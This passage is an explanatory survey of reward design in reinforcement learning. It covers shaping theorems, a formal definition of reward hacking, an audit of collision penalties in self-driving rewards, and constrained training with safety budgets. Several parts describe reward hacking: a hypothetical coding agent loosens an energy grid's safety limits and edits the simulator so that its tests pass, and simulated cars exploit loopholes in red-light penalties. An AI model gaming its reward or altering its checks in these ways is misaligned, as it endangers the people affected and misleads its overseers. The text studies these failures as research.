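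Even when the reward accounts for the danger, the theorem is about the best policy, not the mistakes an agent makes while learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Each agent saw only a small part of the grid at a time. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower routes, and stepping into lava ended the run with no points.

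One of their potentials was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, including in the lava. So when the agent is halfway to the goal, a step into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a complete run, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so dying is never the best policy. But the agent hasn't learned this early in training, and the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava during that period.

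Lowering the potential near the lava, as a warning, would not make the agent safe. The potential is still zero in the lava itself, so the change can't penalize the fatal step. It may also discourage the agent from using the only way through, because the gap is in the same row as the lava.

A potential based on the shortest walkable route helped agents learn the lava task faster, but the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit over having no bonus. When agents got a bonus only for approaching the goal, they did not learn the task in any of 20 runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would earn about 2 points after discounting, at least as much as an agent could earn by going directly to the goal, including the bonuses along the way.

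Even with the guarantee, agents got stuck in loops in some runs on a similar grid with a wall in place of the lava. This happened when the agent had the smaller window and the shortest-route potential. One possible cause was that, with a negative potential and a discount of 0.99, the formula gives a small bonus for standing still, and the bonus is larger further from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that the agent lost reward by standing still, but the loops remained.

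The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many current methods revise the extra reward during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Some extensions of the theorem hold, including one for potentials that depend on time, but others have failed. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues found that a published method for converting bonuses into potential form could still change the best policy. Their own method gradually reduces the bonus so that the agent is learning from the original reward by the end of training.

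### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A potential-based bonus preserves the ranking of policies, so an agent that improves its shaped return also improves its original return. A designer who adds a real safety term would like a similar property: that improving the written reward never leaves the user worse off. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines how far a proxy can differ from the true reward and still have this property.

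Write J for a policy's expected return. The true reward and the proxy form a hackable pair if the set of policies under consideration contains two, A and B, such that

J_true(A) < J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable but useless. The main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, every other unhackable proxy ranks them exactly as the true reward does. (The theorem sets aside a true reward that is itself indifferent between all policies.)

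The delivery robot example shows why the condition is so strict. The robot's written reward equals the manager's utility when the weight is 20, but suppose the designer guesses 15.

| Policy | Manager's utility | Written score at w = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 50 | 55 |
| Corridor | 20 | 40 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each hour: detour or parked | 25 | 27.5 |

The written reward ranks the first three policies correctly, but it puts the corridor above the coin toss, though the manager would prefer the toss. Switching from the coin toss to the corridor would raise the robot's score from 27.5 to 40 and lower the manager's utility from 25 to 20. If the robot can mix the three options in any proportions, only a weight of exactly 20 avoids every such reversal.

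This argument relies on a policy that can toss a coin and stick to the result for an hour. The theorem covers policies that choose afresh at every step, possibly at random, according to the current state. Its proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If two such sums never differ on whether a small change of policy is an improvement, they must rank all policies the same way.

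The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the current step. It assumes nothing about how actions lead from one state to another. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Each of these sets still leaves room to adjust a policy slightly in every direction, which is the only property the proof requires of a set of policies.

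Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies avoids this problem. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, if the robot has only its three unmixed options, every weight from 10 to 25 is unhackable. Above 25, parking scores higher than the corridor, although the manager prefers the corridor. The policies without randomness also form a finite list if there are finitely many states and actions. The Icarus checklist also narrowed the choice of policies, but a short list of actions is not enough by itself, because an agent that can choose among them at random still has infinitely many policies.

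Even with a finite list, some proxies are hackable. Suppose a robot cleans three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth twice as much. Rough weights can also make a reward hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward ranks a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen.

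The definition is arguably too strict, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concedes. It counts a reversal between two policies even if training would never find either. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle find a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. That possibility makes its reward hackable but is no reason to worry. At w = 15 the delivery robot's reward is hackable too, yet the detour is still the highest-scoring policy. Unhackability is sufficient to prevent hacking but not necessary. When Pan and colleagues optimised hand-built proxies in nine settings, reward hacking occurred in five.

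### Fixed proxies and capable agents

A simulated bicycle riding in circles does little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the reward afterwards. They ask what happens as agents become more capable if their rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how they achieve it.

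Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines, the contemporary value and the primordial value. The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network follows such a policy. It falls over and lies on the floor, doing neither good nor harm. The primordial value is the best expected result from maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly generated reward would be far more dangerous than the untrained one, because it might rearrange the world into something people could not live in.

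Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D depends on the safety threshold V and on q, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result from that arbitrary reward:

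D = V log(V/q) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 2, D is in bits. It grows as q approaches zero, and it roughly tracks the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The agent may be unable to bring about that outcome, so the designer in effect has to supply about 1/p alternatives. Shapiro's user similarly had to rate every situation the agent could perceive.

If V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, they suggest, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not directly on how long their descriptions are. The terabyte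 estimate holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes nearly as much information as describing it in full. This is possible if most conceivable records are meaningless noise, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability varies within a group, the group is easier to reach than any one of its outcomes, and the designer needs to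 supply less information.

Their example of a catastrophe involves a surrogate term much like those in earlier cases. A coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes leave the grid at serious risk of a major blackout. An agent acting at random could hardly have made them, since it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. The designer could ban both tricks after discovering them, but others would remain, as with the delivery robot's horn.

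Their third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the contemporary value, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, so that choosing among them can help. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from those policies, and a larger penalty means weaker optimisation. The theorem proves that a suitable level exists but does not show how to find it.

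Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a trained language model close to its original version or by stopping training early, but this also limits how useful the agent can become. Marklund and colleagues propose instead to keep updating the proxy as the agent works, using feedback from the designer and questions from the agent. The theorems would not cover such a system, because they assume a reward fixed in advance. They also don't fit many deployed systems, which developers stop training before release and which therefore no longer explicitly maximise any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a system of this kind is safe.

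## Collision penalties in published self-driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined the collision penalties that researchers had chosen when training self-driving cars by reward. They gathered 19 publications, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 closely. They usually had to write to the researchers, because only one of the 10 papers gave its full reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

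"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight checks to published self-driving rewards. Failing some of these checks shows that a reward is flawed, while failing the others only warns that it may be.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Flaw |
| Preferences | Ranking two trips in the opposite order from nearly everybody | Flaw |
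| Risk | Tolerating more danger than people would | Flaw |
| Loopholes | Encouraging a bad habit that trained cars display | Flaw |
| Missing outcomes | Leaving out something people want from a trip | Warning |
| Double counting | Charging for the same outcome under two headings | Warning |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent learns well | Warning |
| Description | Publishing too little for others to reconstruct the task | Warning |

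### Points for good habits

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly contained shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The shaping rewarded cars for keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, and one paper's reward penalised having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the outcomes the designers wanted, or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based bonuses. Only one discussed the harm from shaping. Its reward encouraged a racing car to stay in the centre of the track, so the car always tried to do so and took worse lines through the bends.

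Knox and colleagues object in particular to a penalty for changing lanes, because it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. Another of the rewards, published by Min, Kim and Huh in 2019 for highway driving, subtracts 0.25 points for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Suppose the driver alongside is weaving, and the car is near the end of its run, so a crash would lose it little future reward. Changing lanes then raises the expected reward only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 0.25/10, or 2.5 percentage points. A car maximizing this reward would therefore stay in its lane even if the risk of a collision were 2% there and zero in the next lane.

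### A crash halfway or no trip at all

To check whether the rewards matched people's preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the car to stay parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

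One of the seven rewards came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an urban driving simulator that many later researchers have used. It gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress and a small bonus for gaining speed. It deducts up to 2 points for leaving the lane but only 0.00002 points for destroying the car, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The collision term therefore has practically no effect, though a car that crashes still loses the points it could have earned over the rest of the run. That loss gives a competent driver a reason to avoid crashing, but doesn't give a driver who is bound to crash any reason to stay parked.

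CIRL, a system from 2018, takes away 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also gives the car a point for each kilometre per hour of its speed, ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car earns back the 100 points in a fifth of a second. The table shows the returns that Knox and colleagues calculated for these two rewards and for one of the two that passed, which Isele and colleagues designed in 2018 for crossing an intersection.

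| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

### Kilometres per crash

Nobody who sets out on a drive is certain to crash or certain to arrive, so a reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure the risk it tolerates, Knox and colleagues imagine a gamble. With probability p the car completes its trip, and otherwise it crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which this gamble has the same expected return as staying parked:

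p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, each kilometre adds 10 points, a crash subtracts 100 and parking scores 0. A completed trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is one third. At that rate, there are two crashes after 5 km each for every completed 10 km trip, which makes two crashes in 20 km of driving, or one every 10 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should drive rather than park.

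In general,

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + ½) × trip length

In the example, this is a tenth of the crash penalty, because the points earned between crashes have to offset the penalty for each crash. If the designer wants driving to score higher than parking only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the penalty has to be 10 million points.

The published rewards fell far short of this. In the intersection reward, driving and waiting earn the same when the car crashes about once for every five successful crossings, or once every 0.11 km. For the other reward that passed the earlier check, written for a car moving through crowds, the figure is 1.02 km per crash. The remaining seven set no limit, since even a car that is certain to crash halfway earns more than a parked one. All nine tolerate more frequent crashes than Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk teenage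 driver, about one every 2,000 km. They calculated this by multiplying the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to real-road standards. But even the safest reward falls short of the drunk teenager by a factor of 2,000, so better assumptions are unlikely to close the gap.

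Human crash rates are only a rough guide to what the indifference point should be. Most people would still drive if the risk were somewhat higher, so their indifference points must be at more crashes per kilometre than they actually have. Knox and colleagues use the teenagers' crash rates as loose bounds because American law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving.

### Tuning until the car drives

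The penalties were probably so low because designers chose them by trial and error. The eight author teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues all worked this way. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. A car that doesn't move is an obvious failure, and lowering the collision penalty is an easy way to fix it. Once the car drives, nothing similar prompts the designer to raise the penalty again.

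A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the learning method and length of training that the designer used. It also biases comparisons, because other methods have to learn from a reward adjusted to help the designer's method. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: tuning a shaping bonus that is separate from the true reward, and correcting the true reward if watching the car reveals something about what people want from it.

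They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions, and suspect that trial and error had removed any that existed. This is some reassurance about the situations the designers tested, but not about others.

### The objection that a car would never move

With a penalty of 10 million points, a beginner that crashes every 100 metres earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 100 million. It soon learns to stay parked, like the novice delivery robot. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a real reward with the same problem. It penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress, so the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car is to stand still. The car learned to drive anyway, partly because it was also imitating human drivers, and partly because the traffic around it was a replay of recorded journeys, in which the recorded cars would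 run into anything that stood in their way.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a heavy penalty without this problem. Designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the 10-points-per-kilometre example, driving beats parking only if the penalty is below these values:

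| Current rate of crashes | Penalty at which driving and parking are equal |
|---|---|
| One per 0.1 km | 1 |
| One per 10 km | 100 |
| One per 1,000 km | 10,000 |
| One per million km | 10 million |

The leniency is temporary, so it doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward. Knox and colleagues did not test the idea, and it gets harder to carry out towards the bottom of the table. A car that crashes once per million kilometres has to drive several million before anyone can be confident of its crash rate, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

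To choose the final value, Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth a dollar and one crash in a thousand killed somebody, deaths would add $11,600 to the average cost of a crash, before counting injuries and repairs. That would equal the value of 11,600 km of travel.

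### Waiting behind an obstacle

A collision penalty also has to outweigh what the car loses by waiting. One of the rewards in the audit, which Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka designed in 2019 for a roundabout, subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second to encourage speed, and 10 points for a collision. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road. If we ignore discounting, the car loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as by driving into the lorry, and the crash ends the run, so the car stops losing points. If the penalty were ten times larger, the car would still have a reason to crash whenever it expected to wait longer than 100 seconds.

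Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, identify this conflict between progress and safety as a common weakness of driving rewards. They also criticise flat collision penalties, which penalise a scrape in a car park as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed and don't reward avoiding near misses. They recommend combining a collision penalty that depends on severity with a continuous measure of risk, such as time to collision, which the safe Icarus driver used. A short time to collision nearly always means danger, whereas a short distance may be normal in slow traffic.

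In a later paper, *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) redesigned the reward with the blocked road in mind. They removed the penalty for running out of time, since a car at a busy junction may have good reason to wait. Their collision penalty doubles between a standstill and top speed, which gives a car that can't avoid a crash a reason to brake first. They also scaled the other terms from zero to one and weighted them by priority. If each level has half the weight of the one above, for example, progress has a weight of 1, keeping to the lane centre and the desired speed 0.5, and comfort 0.25. They feared that the car would never move if progress came last, as it does in some priority schemes.

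The reward's main addition is a risk penalty, which is greatest when two vehicles are about to touch and fades almost to nothing at a safe clearance. One version uses a fixed clearance, and another uses a clearance that depends on the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles. The distance ahead matters most when the car is following another, and the sideways gap matters more when it is passing an oncoming car or an obstacle.

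At simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than the rewards Abouelazm and colleagues compared it with, and the cars also got further along their routes. The reward still relies on judgement, because they chose the weight of the collision penalty by experiment. The risk term is also partly a hint about how to drive, and it could discourage a car from squeezing through a narrow gap when that is safest.

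### A single reward for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues instead removed most of the terms, in response to designs such as Roach, a driving agent whose reward is a sum of terms for having the right speed, position and direction, as calculated by simple rules at each moment. These terms give an agent early in training plenty of guidance, but they also created a loophole that Jaeger and colleagues observed in training. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing at one collects reward continuously. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect the easy reward at the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights, apparently because it could collect the same reward if they turned red.

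The CaRL reward at each step is

reward = share of route completed × soft penalty factors − T

The share is the percentage of the route that the car covered during that step, so the whole route is worth 100 points. Each soft penalty factor is 1 when the car follows the corresponding rule and less than 1 when it doesn't. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that covered 1% of the route while speeding would earn half a point instead of one. A collision ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. T is a further penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise. Standing still earns nothing, so the car no longer gains reward by waiting at green lights.

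Changing the batch size had very different effects on policies trained with the two rewards. The batch is the experience a learner averages over before each adjustment to its policy, and larger batches let designers spread the training over more computers. Jaeger and colleagues measured the results with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

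| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batches, the Roach reward produced cars that did not drive at all on many routes. A stationary car in the right place, facing the right way, scores well on two of the three terms. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise move the learner away from this behavior. With small batches, the simple reward gave worse results than the Roach reward, so the Roach reward's extra guidance did help when training was limited.

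Training on 300 million samples with even larger batches raised CaRL's score to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a rule-based driver with advance information about each hazard scored 73. On nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic recordings, CaRL scored 91.3 against replayed traffic and 90.6 against traffic that reacts. It scored highest among the learned drivers that Jaeger and colleagues compared, though a rule-based driver scored slightly higher. The nuPlan simulation continues after the car finishes its route, when completing the route no longer gives it a reason to avoid crashing, so they had to add a survival bonus.

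CaRL's reward would fail the check on preferences because a car that crashes halfway through the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that stays parked earns zero. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that a policy early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. The driving score has the same defect, because a car that crashes halfway still gets credit for half the route.

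Knox and colleagues pointed out another weakness of rewarding each percentage of the route equally. A car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out, although most passengers would choose the second car.

### Training one policy for many weights

Designers can also put off choosing the weights until after training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulator called Gigaflow, where one neural network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The reward is a sum of terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, stopping at red lights and comfort, among others. At the start of each run, the simulator draws random weights for each agent and gives them to the network as input, along with what the agent can see.

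The network therefore learns how to drive for a range of rewards. An agent drives aggressively when its collision weight is low and cautiously when it is high. Agents can't see one another's weights, so a cautious driver learns to allow for reckless ones. The designer can later change the driving style by entering new weights, without retraining. For instance, lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more likely to run them.

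The agents drove 1.6 billion simulated km in under ten days of training. The resulting policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, ahead of the previous best of 92.2. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also filled a simulated world with copies of the policy, all given reward weights that put safety first. The copies averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, though one study of San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km. The comparison favours the simulated cars because they share the road only with equally careful copies of themselves.

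Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with impatience mainly by changing the simulator. With discounting, a long enough wait can reduce the value of reaching the goal by more than the penalty for running a red light. Suppose each second of delay reduces that value by 1%, and the penalty is half the original value. At a 10-second light, the car loses about 10% by waiting, so it waits. At a 100-second light, it would lose 63%, so it drives through. In Gigaflow, no light stays red for more than 10 seconds, so agents with a high weight on red lights have no reason to run one. The trained cars also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. They had apparently learned to stop at red lights in general, but with longer lights in training, the same reward might have taught them to drive through. The small time penalty also stops while an agent is stationary, which removes one of the incentives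 to crash into the broken-down lorry.

Jaeger and colleagues object that good weights must still be found after training, and that learning so many styles may take more experience. Gigaflow used about a trillion samples, while a version of CaRL scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a billion. The difference in compute was much smaller because Gigaflow's simulator is so fast.

### Results from 2026

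Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. For each driver, they drew separate reward weights for collisions, red lights and leaving the road at random between 0 and 1. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and they tested them with all the reward weights at their maximum. On three CARLA benchmarks, one of their two models scored 29, 17 and 23, and the other, which crashed more often, scored 30, 27 and 18. Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92.

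Some of the gap came from reward hacking. In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car loses points for crossing it. The line doesn't extend into the oncoming lane, so the car sometimes swerved into that lane to get around it and went through the intersection without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. A heavier penalty would only have made the detour more attractive, as it did with the delivery robot's horn. They suggest also penalising cars for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

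In most of the other violations, the car had crossed the line legally, but the light changed before it was fully inside the intersection. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward did not.

Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for driving past stop signs or yield signs, because the map of Tartu doesn't distinguish between them and yield signs are much more common. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was nobody the car needed to yield to. In another 24% it stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. They also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter, so the cars seem to have been negotiating with each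 other and ignoring the signs.

The weights did change how the cars drove. Drivers with a very low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Pairs of drivers who both had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of crashes. At least one such driver would be expected in about 19% of pairs, but 49% of crashes involved one. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a high collision weight gives a driver only limited protection against one with a low weight.

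By the indifference test, even the most cautious of these drivers has a very lenient reward. At 10 metres per second, a collision subtracts at most 2 points. The car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, and at that speed the waypoints are about 50 metres apart, so it earns about 5 points per kilometre. Leaving aside the smaller terms, driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 400 metres. Yet the safer of the two models crashed far less often than that on the CARLA benchmarks, and about as rarely as Gigaflow. A skilled driver can usually avoid a crash with very little loss of progress, so even a light penalty is enough. The indifference point is the crash rate above which parking scores better than driving, and a good driver may never come near it. The size of the penalty matters more when avoiding a crash means giving up a lot of progress, as it does for a car stuck behind an obstacle.

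*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) suggests that the traffic in training can matter as much as the reward. Cars trained against copies of themselves with a simple reward almost never crashed into other copies, but they were less safe among cars that followed fixed rules. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The paper describes Gigaflow's random weights as a promising remedy because they expose each car to many kinds of driver, but it notes that designers then have to search for a good distribution of weights instead of good weights.

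Another approach adds a term for driving like a human, on the theory that people can predict and cooperate with such a car more easily. *SPACeR* (2025) takes this reward from a large model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human demonstrations to keep the learned policy close to human behaviour. For cars trained on 100 maps, half an hour of demonstrations reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps with no human data gave a rate of 3.8%.

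All these drivers get the positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a second network, which sees only camera images, to copy the actions of a rebuilt Gigaflow policy. This student network reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a network learning from reward alone. A student trained this way never receives the collision penalty itself, so it can copy any bad driving that the penalty failed to prevent in its teacher.

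## Fixed penalties and safety budgets in simulated navigation

Designers of self-driving rewards mostly chose their penalty weights by trial and error. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a search succeeds as the number of requirements grows. Roy and Girgis did the work at the games company Ubisoft, where a designer might want a computer-controlled character to reach a place without walking through lava.

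Their agent had to cross a small arena to a goal. It earned a little reward for progress and more for arriving. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward was

reward = task reward − w1 × (not looking) − w2 × (in lava) − w3 × (no energy)

where each bracket is 1 if the agent is breaking that requirement and 0 if it isn't. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the scale of the task reward to ten times that scale, and trained an agent for every combination.

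| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, so every weight produced an agent that looked often enough. With weights from 0.1 to 2, the agent could also be good at reaching the goal. Lava gets in the way much more, and most of the 49 agents either spent too long in it or did badly at the task. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1.

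Each new requirement multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven. That would matter less if designers could set each weight separately. If one value of the energy penalty worked regardless of the other weights, the two successful pairs would have given at least two successes among the 343 combinations. The weights probably interact, because the agent responds only to the total reward. A new penalty reduces the total reward for the trip to the goal, so a lava penalty that used to send the agent around the lava may now lead it to give up on the goal.

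The designer also can't be sure that bad weights caused a failed run. Roy and colleagues point out that training may not find the best policy even when the reward is right.

### A budget instead of a weight

Fixed weights also cannot make the delivery robot aim for two close passes an hour, even if the manager would accept that many, because the robot makes four an hour in the corridor and one on the detour.

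In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states the limit directly:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every requirement k

Here J_R is the expected task return of policy π, J_k is the expected amount of the k-th kind of harm, and d_k is the safety budget for it. The usual way to solve this problem is to give each requirement a multiplier, λ_k, and train the agent to maximise

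J_R(π) − Σ λ_k × (J_k(π) − d_k)

The multiplier does the job of a weight, but the training program keeps adjusting it:

new λ_k = max(0, λ_k + η × (J_k − d_k))

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. A multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. (Chatbot developers have used the same method, with a separate model to measure harm.)

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of two close passes an hour, η is 1, and the program adjusts the multiplier after every hour, starting from 0.5. The robot takes the corridor, goes two passes over budget, and the multiplier rises by 2. This continues until the multiplier reaches 10.5, when the detour becomes the better option. From then on, the robot repeats a three-hour cycle:

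| Multiplier | Corridor's score | Detour's score | Route taken | Close passes | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 58 | 59.5 | Detour | 1 | 9.5 |
| 9.5 | 62 | 60.5 | Corridor | 4 | 11.5 |
| 11.5 | 54 | 58.5 | Detour | 1 | 10.5 |

The robot spends a third of its time in the corridor and two thirds on the detour. It averages two close passes and 80 points an hour from deliveries, the most it can earn within the budget. With smaller adjustments, the multiplier settles at 10, where both routes score 60, so neither is better. To meet the budget on average in every hour, a policy has to choose its route at random, taking the corridor with probability one third. A fixed reward always has a best policy that doesn't choose at random.

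The budget limits only the average, so people in the corridor still get four close passes in a bad hour. It also implies a multiplier of 10, which makes the robot give up 10 points of deliveries for each close pass it avoids, but the manager thinks each pass is as bad as losing 20 points. By her standards, the mixture is worth 40 points an hour, while always taking the detour would be worth 50. She should have set the budget at one. A designer can use a budget if she knows how much harm is acceptable, or a weight if she knows how bad each instance is.

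A budget doesn't stop the robot from using its horn. A robot that sounds its horn in the corridor earns 95 points and records no close passes, so it satisfies any budget. If the budget is two, the best policy is to drive down the corridor with the horn half the time and silently the other half, which earns 97.5 points with two close passes an hour. The multiplier settles at 1.25. To a designer watching the training, the robot would seem to be delivering more parcels within its budget, and to be giving up only an eighth as much reward as before for each close pass it avoids. Cutting the budget to zero would make the robot sound its horn all the time.

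### Five requirements at once

Roy and colleagues made budgets easier to choose by measuring each requirement as a share of time. The budget for lava, for instance, is 1% of steps. With less natural units, a designer may first have to train an unconstrained agent to find out how much harm is normal.

The agent could learn the task while meeting any one of the five requirements tested. With all five imposed together, it met them all but failed the task completely. It had settled into a trivial routine that kept it within the limits and was hard to leave without breaking one of them.

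A safeguard in Roy and colleagues' method was part of the cause. A multiplier keeps rising for as long as the agent fails a requirement, and a very large one can wreck training. To demonstrate this, they gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps before replacing it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented this by scaling the multipliers and the weight on the task so that they always add up to 1. But when several requirements are unmet, the multipliers for those requirements take up most of the total and leave little weight for the task.

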